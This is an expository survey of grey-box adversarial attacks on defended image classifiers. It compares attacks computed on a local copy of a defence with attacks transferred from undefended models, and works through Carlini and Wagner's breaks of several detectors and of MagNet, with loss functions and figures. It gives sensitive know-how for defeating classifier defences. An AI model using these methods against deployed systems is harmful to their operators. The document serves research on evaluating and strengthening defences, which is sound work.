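# Grey-box attacks on defended classifiers: attacking a local copy of the defence versus transferring from an undefended model

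## What the attacker knows, and how an attack carries over to another model

In a grey-box attack on a defended classifier, the attacker knows how the defence works but does not have the classifier's trained parameters. The attacker can train a local copy by the same method, compute an attack on it, and use that attack against the real classifier. In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner used this method to break a defence called MagNet. Their paper, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, recommends that researchers testing a defence against this kind of attacker compute their attacks on a copy of the defence, because such attacks succeed more often than attacks computed on an undefended model, which was the usual test. Later experiments give mixed evidence for this claim, and comparing them takes some care because papers use the same terms for different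 attackers.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks that sort images. Such a network computes one raw score per class from the pixel values x. The score for class i is called a logit and written Z(x)ᵢ. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

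An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They kept a network's parameters fixed and adjusted the image until the answer changed, whereas training adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's error on given images. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong class that the attacker picked in advance, which is harder.

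Two norms are commonly used to measure how much an attack changes an image. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, turning one pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1 under both norms. Changing all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1 gives 0.1 under L∞ but 2.8 under L2. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception exactly.

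Three datasets recur. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, 32 pixels on a side. ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A result on MNIST alone deserves some caution because Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that defences which made attacks somewhat harder on MNIST did little to hinder them on CIFAR-10.

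### Transfer between models

An adversarial example computed on one network often fools another. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the example on one network, the source model, and uses it to try to fool another, the target model.

Szegedy and colleagues measured how well an attack carries over by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and training separate networks on each. They altered test images until a network trained on one half misread all of them, then tested the other networks on the altered images. A network of the same design, trained on the other half, misread only 5.9%. When they scaled the same changes up, from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, that figure rose to 43%. Random noise of the larger size caused 2.7% errors, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. A network of a different design, trained on the same half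 as the attacked network, misread 26.2% of the images with the smaller changes and 98% of those with the larger ones.

Part of the explanation may be that separately trained networks learn similar things. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noticed that networks fooled by the same image often agree on the wrong class. They suggested that networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead the others. They also found that adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions along the direction of attack, so a second model can differ a little and still be fooled. They did not think this explained every shared mistake.

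Transfer is not reliable. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says that an attacker who trains a model on their own data depends partly on luck. The attacker can improve the odds by sending inputs to the target and training the source model to imitate its outputs. If queries are impossible, the attacker can instead build inputs that fool several source models at once. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow reproduces, images built to fool four ImageNet networks reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which the attackers had not used, to between 0% and 6%.

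### The Carlini-Wagner attack and its confidence margin

Scaling up a finished perturbation, as Szegedy and colleagues did, is a crude way to make it transfer. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 has a setting for the purpose. For an image x and a chosen wrong class t, the attacker looks for an image x′ that solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′)

where

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

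The first term is the squared L2 distortion. The second compares the logit of class t with the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive while another class leads, zero at a tie, and negative once t leads. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its old label. If c is too large, the distance term has almost no effect and the image changes more than necessary. The attacker searches for c by binary search, running gradient descent for each value. In their 2016 comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 descent steps for each value.

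The number κ is the confidence margin. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling as soon as the logit of class t equals the highest other logit, so the attack ends with an image right at the source model's decision boundary. With κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until the logit of t leads by 20. Reaching that lead takes more distortion, but it helps the attack transfer to another model. The target model's boundary lies in a slightly different place, so an image that only just crosses the source's boundary may not cross the target's.

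Carlini and Wagner found that the share of examples that transferred rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. *TREND* (2020) reports that raising κ from 0 to 30 improved transfer but increased distortion in both norms. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 image classifiers, found that a higher κ improved transfer only slightly and made the attack fail more often on the source model. A simpler iterative attack transferred better at every setting. κ is measured in logits, whose scale differs between networks, so the same κ can be a wide margin on one model and a narrow one on another.

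Carlini and Wagner also proposed testing a defence by computing high-confidence examples on an undefended model and checking whether the defended model misclassifies them too. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, failed this test. A year later, the same two researchers called an undefended source model insufficient. This is compatible with their earlier advice, because failing the transfer test shows that a defence is broken, while a defence that passes may still be vulnerable to examples computed on a better source model.

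### Projected gradient descent

The other standard method starts from a fixed budget. The attacker decides how much distortion to allow, usually a maximum change ε to any pixel, and looks for the image within that limit on which the model's loss (its training error measure) is highest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did this with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at a random point inside the limit, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the limit, the attack projects it back to the nearest allowed point, and then repeats:

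xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL) )

Here L is the loss and Π is the projection. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step of the same kind, and according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) it underestimates a network's worst-case vulnerability. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They took this as a sign that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes.

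Studies that use the Carlini-Wagner attack tend to report how much distortion an attacker needs, with a success rate close to 100%, while studies that use PGD report how often the model is still right at a given ε. A defence that raises the needed distortion by a third can therefore look useless in a Carlini-Wagner study and quite good in a PGD study, if the chosen ε falls between the distortion needed without the defence and the distortion needed with it.

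### White-box, black-box and the attackers in between

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including its parameters. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the target and relies on queries or other models. These two ends of the scale are fairly clear, and most of the confusion is about what else an attacker may know.

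Goodfellow's 2018 slide "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks" lists what a paper should specify about the attacker. This includes whether the attacker knows the task, the learning algorithm, the architecture and the learned parameters, whether they can query the system, and whether queries return probabilities or only the predicted class. He complained that researchers use "black box" inconsistently. Mądry and colleagues, for example, use it for transfer attacks by someone who knows the rough architecture and the training data.

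Carlini and Wagner avoided some of this in their 2017 study of ten detectors, which are defences that flag adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. They defined three attackers by what each one knows:

- The zero-knowledge attacker computes adversarial examples on the undefended model and is not aware that a detector exists.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows which detector is in place and how the defenders trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
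- The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters, and tries to fool classifier and detector together.

Carlini and Wagner simulate a limited-knowledge attacker by training a substitute in the same way as the original, on separate data of similar size and quality. They run a white-box attack on the substitute and then check whether the resulting examples fool the original. Where the classifier and the detector are separate networks, they give the attacker the classifier, so that the experiment measures only what the detector adds. This is the local-copy attack, although the paper calls it "black-box".

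They consider this test worth running only when the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded. If an attacker who doesn't know about the detector already succeeds, the test is unnecessary, and if an attacker who knows every parameter fails, one who knows less should fail too. Gradient masking is an exception to this last inference. It happens when a defence makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Goodfellow points out that such a defence can stop white-box attacks that follow gradients but still be fooled by examples made on another model. Defensive distillation masked gradients by making the logits so large (their total size averaged 482, against 5.8 in an ordinary network) that the gradients of the output probabilities rounded to zero. This left older attacks without a usable gradient, but the Carlini-Wagner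 attack, which works on the logits directly, succeeded every time.

### Three attackers called "grey-box"

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, use "graybox" for an attacker who knows the protected classifier completely and everything about the defence except its parameters. This attacker knows the defence's structure, settings, training set and number of passes over the data, but cannot recover the parameters by repeating the training, which starts from random values and gives different parameters each time. In November 2017 Carlini and Wagner adopted the same meaning to attack MagNet under its own threat model. The graybox attacker is close to their limited-knowledge attacker, who differs mainly in lacking the exact training data.

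Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, published in the same month, use "grey-box" to mean nearly the opposite. Their attacker has the classifier's architecture and parameters but is unaware of the defence. Gowda and Yuan (2020) define the term the same way in *Using an ensemble color space model to tackle adversarial examples*. This usage is still current. In *STYLEAT*, a study of face recognition by Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), grey-box attackers have the undefended model but no access to the defence. Carlini and Wagner would call most of these attackers zero-knowledge. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls an attacker wholly unaware of the defence "oblivious (black-box)" and uses "gray-box" for one who knows the technique but not the exact parameters.

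*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Its grey-box attacker knows the defence is there and can run images through it and see the results, but cannot compute gradients through it. The paper credits its levels of attacker knowledge to Carlini and Wagner, although their limited-knowledge attacker has no access to the trained defence. The black-box attacker in *Keep It Real* does not know about the defence but may use the classifier's gradients. Guo and colleagues call this attacker grey-box.

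| What the attacker has | Name from here on | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| The undefended classifier with its parameters, and no knowledge of the defence | Oblivious | Zero-knowledge (Carlini and Wagner); grey-box (Guo and colleagues, Gowda and Yuan); black-box (Räber and colleagues) |
| The recipe for the defence, but not its parameters | Grey-box | Grey-box (Meng and Chen); limited-knowledge or black-box (Carlini and Wagner) |
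| A working defence to run forwards, without gradients | Forward-only | Grey-box (Räber and colleagues) |
| Everything, including all parameters | White-box | Perfect-knowledge (Carlini and Wagner) |

From here on, unless stated otherwise, "grey-box" refers to Meng and Chen's attacker, who knows the defence and how the defender trained it but not the resulting parameters. Only this attacker is sure to have everything needed to build a local copy the way the defender built the original.

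Guo and colleagues report that their best defences eliminate 60% of grey-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. They computed both kinds of attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image network, but the target in the black-box case was a network retrained on transformed images. Both figures therefore measure how well the defences stop perturbations made for an undefended network, not attacks by someone who has studied the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, designed a white-box attack around the transformations and reduced the accuracy of the strongest one to 0%, at the smallest distortion that Guo and colleagues had considered. An attacker who knew how the defence was built but not the model's parameters would have a success rate somewhere between these results, but neither paper reports it.

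A forward-only attacker may fail solely because it lacks gradients, which someone with the recipe could compute on a trained copy of the defence. But the forward-only attacker has the advantage of seeing the real defence's outputs rather than a copy's. Neither attacker is strictly stronger, so a defence that withstands one may still fail against the other.

### Adaptive or oblivious, direct or transferred

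Two further distinctions are often confused. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designed it around the particular defence, and oblivious if the attacker didn't know that a defence existed. Separately, an attack is direct if the attacker computes it on the target itself, and transferred if the attacker computes it on another model.

The usual test, which builds the attack on an undefended model, is oblivious and transferred. It counts as a transfer attack even when the attacker has the classifier's exact weights, because the target is the classifier together with its defence. Meng and Chen likewise describe MagNet plus the classifier as a new classifier. A white-box attack with a loss function written for the defence is adaptive and direct. An attack can also be direct without being adaptive. Carlini and Wagner ran their unmodified attack on networks hardened with random noise and a bounded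 activation function, and it succeeded every time.

An attack on a local copy of the defence is both adaptive and a transfer attack. The attacker designs it against a source model that includes the defence, but it must then work on a target whose parameters the attacker doesn't know. Papers that equate "transfer" with "weak" or "unaware" miss this case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. They add that Carlini and Wagner regret not making clear in 2017 that they included such an attacker only to show how weak some defences were. This objection does not apply to transfer attacks from a local copy, because the attacker knows about the defence.

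An attack built on a local copy of the defence can fail against the target for two reasons. It may be too weak to beat the defence even on the copy, or it may succeed on the copy but fail to carry over to the target. An experimenter can tell these apart by reporting the attack's success rate on both the copy and the target.

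## Detectors of adversarial examples, tested against three levels of knowledge

In a May 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers and defeated all ten, even when the attacker lacked the detector's parameters. They tested the same defences against attackers with different levels of knowledge, so their results give a first measure of how much that knowledge helps.

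Some detectors in the study do not allow this comparison because they failed against the oblivious attacker. A statistical test for whole batches of adversarial images could not tell 100 images altered with the Carlini-Wagner attack from clean MNIST digits, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images. A detector that applied a chain of simple classifiers to the network's inner layers rejected over 92% of clean MNIST images and caught only 8% of adversarial ones. Four other defences resisted the oblivious attacker well enough, on at least one dataset, to show the effect of giving the attacker more knowledge.

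Carlini and Wagner required their own attacks to evade the detector at least half the time, even if the defender was willing to reject half of all clean images. A real defender could tolerate far fewer false alarms, probably well under 1%, so a real attacker would have an easier task.

### An extra class for adversarial examples

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added a class for adversarial inputs to the classifier. The defender trains an ordinary network, computes an adversarial example for each training image, and labels these examples "adversarial". The defender then trains a new network on both the clean and adversarial images. For MNIST, this network has eleven outputs, ten for the digits and one for adversarial inputs.

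The defence slightly reduced accuracy on clean digits, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network flagged about 0.5% of clean images by mistake. Grosse and colleagues tested it with the fast gradient sign method and with a saliency-map attack, which changes only the few pixels that matter most. The network flagged 99.78% of the fast-gradient examples at a maximum change of 0.2 per pixel, and 83.76% of the saliency-map examples.

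Carlini and Wagner could not obtain the source code, so they rebuilt the defence and trained it on examples from their own, stronger attack. Their oblivious attacker then generated new examples using the ordinary network from the first step of the recipe. The defended network flagged 98.5% of these and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% of them worked.

The white-box attack needed no new design, because the "adversarial" class adds one more logit that the logit of the attacker's chosen class must exceed. An image classified as the chosen digit has therefore also escaped detection. The attack succeeded every time, and the mean L2 distortion rose by 10%, from 2.05 on the undefended network to 2.26 on the defended one.

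### Splitting the training data to make a copy

For the limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and used the full training procedure to train a defended network on each half. One network was the attacker's copy and the other was the target. The attacker aimed for high confidence on the copy.

The attack succeeded 98% of the time, at a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with the 2.05 needed on an undefended network. Most of the difference comes from having to transfer the attack. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the procedure with two undefended networks, the attack also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distortion of 5.1, so the detector increased the distortion needed for a transfer attack by only 4%.

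Hiding the defended network's parameters more than doubled the distortion the attacker needed, from 2.26 to 5.3. The detector added little to this protection, because an attacker without the parameters needed a distortion of 5.1 even against an ordinary network.

### A detector on the classifier's inner layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to one of the classifier's inner layers. They first trained the classifier, a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10, then computed an adversarial example for every training image and froze the classifier's weights. They then trained the second network to output the probability that an input was adversarial.

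Carlini and Wagner confirmed that this detector caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. It did much worse against their own attack, even when the attacker was oblivious. They found the detector difficult to train, and their best version caught 81% of the adversarial images but also flagged 28% of the clean ones.

To attack the classifier and detector directly, they merged the two into a single function with one extra output:

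G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · max{Z(x)ᵢ}

Here D(x) is the detector's raw score, positive when it considers the input adversarial. A positive score makes the extra output the largest, while a negative score leaves the classifier's own answer as the largest output. The Carlini-Wagner attack can then treat G as an ordinary network. It fooled both the classifier and the detector, and the mean distortion rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

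In the limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner trained one detector on each half of the data and gave the attacker the classifier, so only the detector's parameters were secret. Low-confidence examples computed with one detector evaded the other 84% of the time. High-confidence examples evaded it 98% of the time but had 28% more distortion.

Metzen and colleagues had anticipated an attacker with access to the detector's gradients. They proposed a hardened version, trained on adversarial examples that are recomputed for each training batch against the current detector. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the simpler version, which is trained on examples computed in advance, so their results apply to that version.

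### Kernel density estimation

The other two defences come from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They assumed that natural images occupy a small, structured region of the space of all possible images, and that adversarial changes push an image out of it. Their first detector measures how close an input lies to the training images of the class that the network predicts:

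K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

The sum runs over the training images s in the predicted class t, and φ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, where classes should be easier to separate than in raw pixels. The width σ controls how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. If K(x) is below a threshold, the detector flags the input.

On CIFAR-10 this failed against the oblivious attacker, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. On MNIST it did detect the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a penalty for low density to their loss:

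ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − m , 0 )

where m is the median of −log K over the training set. The penalty disappears once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images. They first found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until it also passed the detector. This took a mean distortion of 3.81, up from 2.05, at which point people may begin to notice that something is wrong with the image.

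The attack succeeded at the same distortion even when the detector's data was hidden. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the remaining 5%, from which the attacker built a separate density estimate. Their white-box attack had already hinted at this result, because it had started with a random sample of only 100 training images to save time.

This is a weaker test of a local copy than the one on Grosse's defence. The attacker had the classifier and so knew φ exactly. Only the images used to compute the average differed, and two samples from the same dataset should give similar averages. The attack did not need to transfer between separately trained networks, a requirement that accounted for most of the distortion in Grosse's case.

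### Dropout randomisation

Density estimates can miss an adversarial image that lies very close to the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second measure, based on dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to reduce overfitting, and normally the network uses all of its neurons afterwards. In this defence the random switching continues after training. The defender runs the same image through the network many times and measures how much the answers vary:

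U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) Σ Fᵣ(x) ‖²

Fᵣ(x) is the list of output probabilities on one random run, and L is the number of runs. U is zero if every run gives the same probabilities. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and gave each neuron a 50% chance of being off. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of examples from the two simple attacks, with under 1% false alarms. It also caught 75% of high-confidence examples from an oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack.

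The merged function that had beaten Metzen's detector did not work here. U depends on the output probabilities rather than the logits, and no value of the constant c balanced the terms of the loss. Carlini and Wagner instead drew a set of fixed networks, each with different neurons switched off, and summed the ordinary attack loss over all of them. If an image fools every network in a large enough sample, it should also fool nearly every network that the defender draws, and the answers will then agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, at a distortion of 3.68.

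They then trained two such networks on different subsets of the data. Adversarial examples computed on one network fooled the other in 90% of cases. Increasing the distortion by 15%, to 4.23, raised the success rate to 98%.

Losing the parameters therefore increased the distortion much less than it had with Grosse's defence, where the distortion more than doubled, because the white-box attack already needed a large distortion. Against an ordinary network, an attacker who knows the parameters knows where the decision boundary lies and can stop just beyond it. With dropout, the boundary moves on every run. The attacker knows the weights but not which neurons will be off, and Carlini and Wagner describe the solution as minimising the expected loss over this randomness. The image must be far enough past the boundary to fool almost any version of the network, and a separately trained network is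 in effect one more version with a slightly different boundary.

The figure of 4.23 is also lower than the 5.1 needed to transfer between two undefended MNIST networks. Carlini and Wagner do not comment on this, and the experiments differ in more than one way. But an attack that averages over many random networks should favour changes that fool them all. Carlini and Wagner later used the same idea against MagNet, when they attacked several copies at once.

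Feinman and colleagues proposed a single detector that takes both density and dropout as inputs. Carlini and Wagner attacked the two separately, so their results do not show how much distortion would be needed to evade the combined detector.

### How much of the success is due to the copy?

Against Grosse's defence, the success rate rose from under 1% for the oblivious attacker to 98% for the attacker with a copy. Other things changed too, so the copy may not account for the whole difference.

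The most obvious difference is distortion. The oblivious examples appear to be the closest ones the attack could find, with a mean distortion of about 2.05, while the examples from the copy averaged 5.3. Larger changes also transfer better between undefended networks, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the defence.

Some evidence suggests that distortion is not the whole explanation. Carlini and Wagner found that the detector also caught high-confidence examples, even when it had been trained only on low-confidence ones, so pushing further in the direction that fools an undefended network did not get past it. But they give neither a detection rate nor a distortion for these examples, so the result can't be compared with the 98% at 5.3.

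The oblivious test was also unusually favourable to the detector, because the attacker used the same network and attack algorithm that the defender had used to compute the "adversarial" training images. An attacker who trained a separate undefended network might produce examples less like the detector's training images and do better. The tests also differed in the amount of training data. The oblivious test used a defended network trained on all of MNIST, while the copy test used two defended networks, each trained on half of it.

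The gap in distortion is probably smaller for Metzen's detector. About 19% of oblivious examples evaded it, at a distortion of around 0.169. Of the low-confidence examples from a copy, 84% evaded it, and their distortion was presumably close to the white-box figure of 0.227. The classifier was the same in both cases, so this is better evidence that modelling the detector helps, though the distortions still differ by about a third.

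A matched experiment would use the same defended target and change only whether the attacker's source model includes the defence. The attacker would train both source models on the same data, separate from the defender's, and use the same architecture, attack, images and target classes. The detector's threshold would stay fixed to keep its false alarm rate constant. The experimenter would compare success rates at equal distortion, or the distortion needed for equal success. Setting the same confidence margin κ on both source models would not guarantee equal distortion. Repeating the training several times would also help, because Metzen's detector was so sensitive to training.

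Carlini and Wagner came close to making this comparison on MNIST. They transferred adversarial examples from one undefended network to another, and from one defended network to another. The missing experiment is a transfer to the defended network from an undefended one trained on the other half of the data, at a distortion of about 5.3.

One of the simplest defences in Carlini and Wagner's study offers a nearly matched comparison between attacks that model the defence and attacks that don't. It replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it before classifying the image. This removed 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples computed without the blur, and an oblivious attacker needed three times the distortion for examples to survive it. When Carlini and Wagner included the blur in the source model, they needed no extra distortion. The classifier and the attack algorithm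 were the same, so the difference comes from modelling the defence. However, a blur has no trained parameters, so anyone who knows how it works can copy it exactly. The result therefore does not show how well an attack transfers from an imperfect copy.

### A closer comparison in Grosse's own paper

Grosse and colleagues had already compared defended and undefended source models. They trained two substitutes on the defender's training data, one with the extra class and one without, and attacked both with the same settings. They used MNIST, DREBIN (Android apps labelled as malicious or harmless) and MicroRNA (medical measurements from blood serum). The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the defended model neither flagged nor classified correctly.

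| Data, attack and defended model | Attack computed on the target itself | On a copy with the extra class | On a model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, saliency map, neural network | close to 100% | 35.8% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, saliency map, neural network | 16.2% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| MNIST, fast gradient at 0.1, neural network | 0.02% (at 0.2) | 0.72% | 1.61% |
| MicroRNA, fast gradient at 1.0, logistic regression | 87.2% | 57.1% | 22.5% |
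| MicroRNA, fast gradient at 1.0, neural network | 0.7% | 0.8% | 24.8% |

In the MicroRNA rows, the source model is of the same type as the target.

The copy was a better source than the undefended model in three of the five cases. In the two cases where it was worse, the attack rarely worked on the defended model even with full access to its parameters, so attacking the copy produced few useful examples to transfer.

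The design of the attacks may explain this. The fast gradient sign method pushes an input away from its correct class without targeting another, and on a defended network the "adversarial" class may be the easiest to reach. Grosse and colleagues instead aimed the saliency-map attack at the most likely ordinary class, so that it avoided the detector. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, flagged only 6.7% of the largest changes, so even the fast gradient sign method worked on it.

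The two saliency-map comparisons are still not fully matched, because that attack stops as soon as it fools the source model, which takes longer when the source is defended. On DREBIN it changed an average of 2.3 features on the undefended network and 5.8 on the defended one, so part of the copy's large advantage may come from making bigger changes. The fast gradient method holds the maximum change equal, and its results favour the copy once and the undefended model twice.

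These attacks are also weak. On MNIST the best result from a copy was 6.7%, and Grosse and colleagues concluded that their defence was robust to transfer attacks. Carlini and Wagner reached 98% from a copy of the same kind, trained on less data, by using a stronger attack and allowing more distortion.

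## MagNet: a defence built for the grey-box setting, and its defeat by local copies

Meng and Chen designed MagNet to resist grey-box attackers. They accepted that an attacker who knew all of its parameters would defeat it, and relied on keeping those parameters secret. An attack from a local copy therefore tests whether that secrecy is enough to protect MagNet.

### How MagNet works

MagNet is a set of small networks that sit in front of an existing classifier and leave it unchanged. The design assumes that natural images lie on or near a thin surface, called a manifold, in the space of all possible pixel patterns. An adversarial image may lie far from the manifold, where no class fits but the classifier must still pick one. It may also lie close to the manifold, at a point where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet uses detectors to reject images far from the manifold and a "reformer"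 to correct images close to it.

Autoencoders do both jobs. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, under constraints that stop it from simply copying every pixel. The defender trains it on clean images only, so the defence isn't tied to any particular attack. If an image x resembles the training images, the autoencoder's output ae(x) should be close to x. If it doesn't, the two should differ more. The basic detector measures this difference, the reconstruction error:

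E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

Here p is 1 or 2, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The detector rejects x if E(x) exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using clean images to limit false alarms. On MNIST, Meng and Chen allowed each detector to reject at most 0.1% of clean validation images.

Some adversarial images have a small reconstruction error, so MagNet can also use a second type of detector. It runs the classifier on both x and ae(x) and compares the two lists of probabilities, P and Q. For a clean image they should be nearly the same. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

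JSD(P, Q) = ½·KL(P, M) + ½·KL(Q, M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P, M) is the sum over classes of Pᵢ·log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ), a standard measure of how far the distribution P is from M. A confident classifier gives almost all of the probability to one class, both before and after reconstruction, which hides any difference between P and Q. MagNet therefore divides the logits by a "temperature" T greater than 1 before the softmax to spread the probabilities out.

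If no detector flags the image, the image goes through the reformer, another autoencoder, and the classifier labels the reformer's output. The reformer should leave a clean image almost unchanged and move an adversarial one back towards the manifold, removing most of the attacker's change.

For MNIST, Meng and Chen used two reconstruction-error detectors and a reformer. For CIFAR-10, they used a reformer, one reconstruction-error detector and two divergence detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40.

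### Autoencoders as secret keys

MagNet relies on having many autoencoders to protect against grey-box attackers. In the slides for their talk, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Chen say that under this model "security rests on model diversity". They took the idea from cryptography. A good cipher has too many possible keys for anyone to try them all, and it is secure as long as no attack works better than trying them. In MagNet, a trained autoencoder serves as the key. The defender trains a collection of them and picks one at random for each session, batch of images or even image.

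The argument needs two assumptions. The attacker must be unable to predict which autoencoder the defender will use, and must also be unable to find an image that fools all of them. Random choice takes care of the first assumption. For the second, Meng and Chen trained the autoencoders together and rewarded them for disagreeing:

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α·Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), a(x))

MSE is the mean squared difference between two images, and a(x) is the average of all the autoencoders' outputs. The first sum rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards outputs that differ from the average, and α sets the weight of this second term. A larger α gives more variety but worse reconstructions. Meng and Chen offered no theoretical reason why autoencoders trained this way should resist transfer attacks, and relied on an experiment instead.

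### Meng and Chen's tests against an oblivious attacker

Meng and Chen first attacked the undefended classifier and checked whether the resulting images got past MagNet. They call this a black-box test, but it is an oblivious one because none of the attacks accounted for the defence. They count MagNet's decision as correct if it either rejects an adversarial image or classifies it correctly.

Against the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, MagNet's accuracy was 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. MagNet did worst against the version of the attack that changes as few pixels as possible (92.0% on MNIST and 77.5% on CIFAR-10) and a small iterative attack on CIFAR-10 (76.3%). Accuracy on clean images fell modestly, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

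MagNet's perfect scores against the two fast-gradient attacks on MNIST are weak evidence for the defence, because the attacks themselves were weak. They changed each pixel by at most 0.005 and 0.01, and the classifier got 96.8% and 91.1% of those images right without any defence.

The Carlini-Wagner attack was a better test, especially because Meng and Chen also varied its confidence margin κ. MagNet's accuracy stayed above 99% on MNIST for every κ from 0 to 40, and above 80% on CIFAR-10 for every κ from 0 to 100, with a dip in the middle of the CIFAR-10 range. The reformer can usually undo the small changes the attacker makes at low κ, and the detectors can catch the large changes made at high κ. At intermediate κ, the reformer has begun to fail and the detectors are not yet reliable. Meng and Chen called this dip a window of opportunity for the attacker, though the Carlini-Wagner attack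 did not manage to exploit it.

These results were the baseline when Carlini and Wagner wrote their reply. An attacker using an undefended source model would apparently fail no matter how high they set κ.

### The test with eight autoencoders

For the grey-box test, Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. They trained each one independently for three passes over the data, then all eight for another ten passes with the reward for disagreement. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier combined with one autoencoder, and tested the resulting images on the classifier combined with each of the eight.

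Accuracy was between 0.0% and 0.1% when the attacker and the defender used the same autoencoder, and between 90.5% and 94.1% (92.6% on average) when they used different ones. When the defender chose at random from the eight autoencoders, accuracy was about 81%. Meng and Chen present the 81% as the realistic figure, and as evidence that diversity raises accuracy from 0 to 80%.

The 81% follows directly from the other two results. The attacker has computed the attack on one of the defender's own eight autoencoders, so the defender picks that one an eighth of the time and is almost always wrong. The other seven-eighths of the time, the defender picks a different one and is right about 92.6% of the time:

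⅛ × 0% + ⅞ × 92.6% ≈ 81%

By the same formula, a collection of 16 autoencoders would give 87% and one of 100 would give 92%. Adding autoencoders only reduces the chance of an exact match and doesn't stop attacks that transfer, so the defence can never do better than 92.6%.

This attacker was in one way stronger than a grey-box attacker, who would not have any of the defender's autoencoders. Against a grey-box attacker using the same attack, accuracy should have been closer to 92.6% than to 81%, although a separately trained autoencoder might resemble the defender's more than the eight autoencoders resembled each other.

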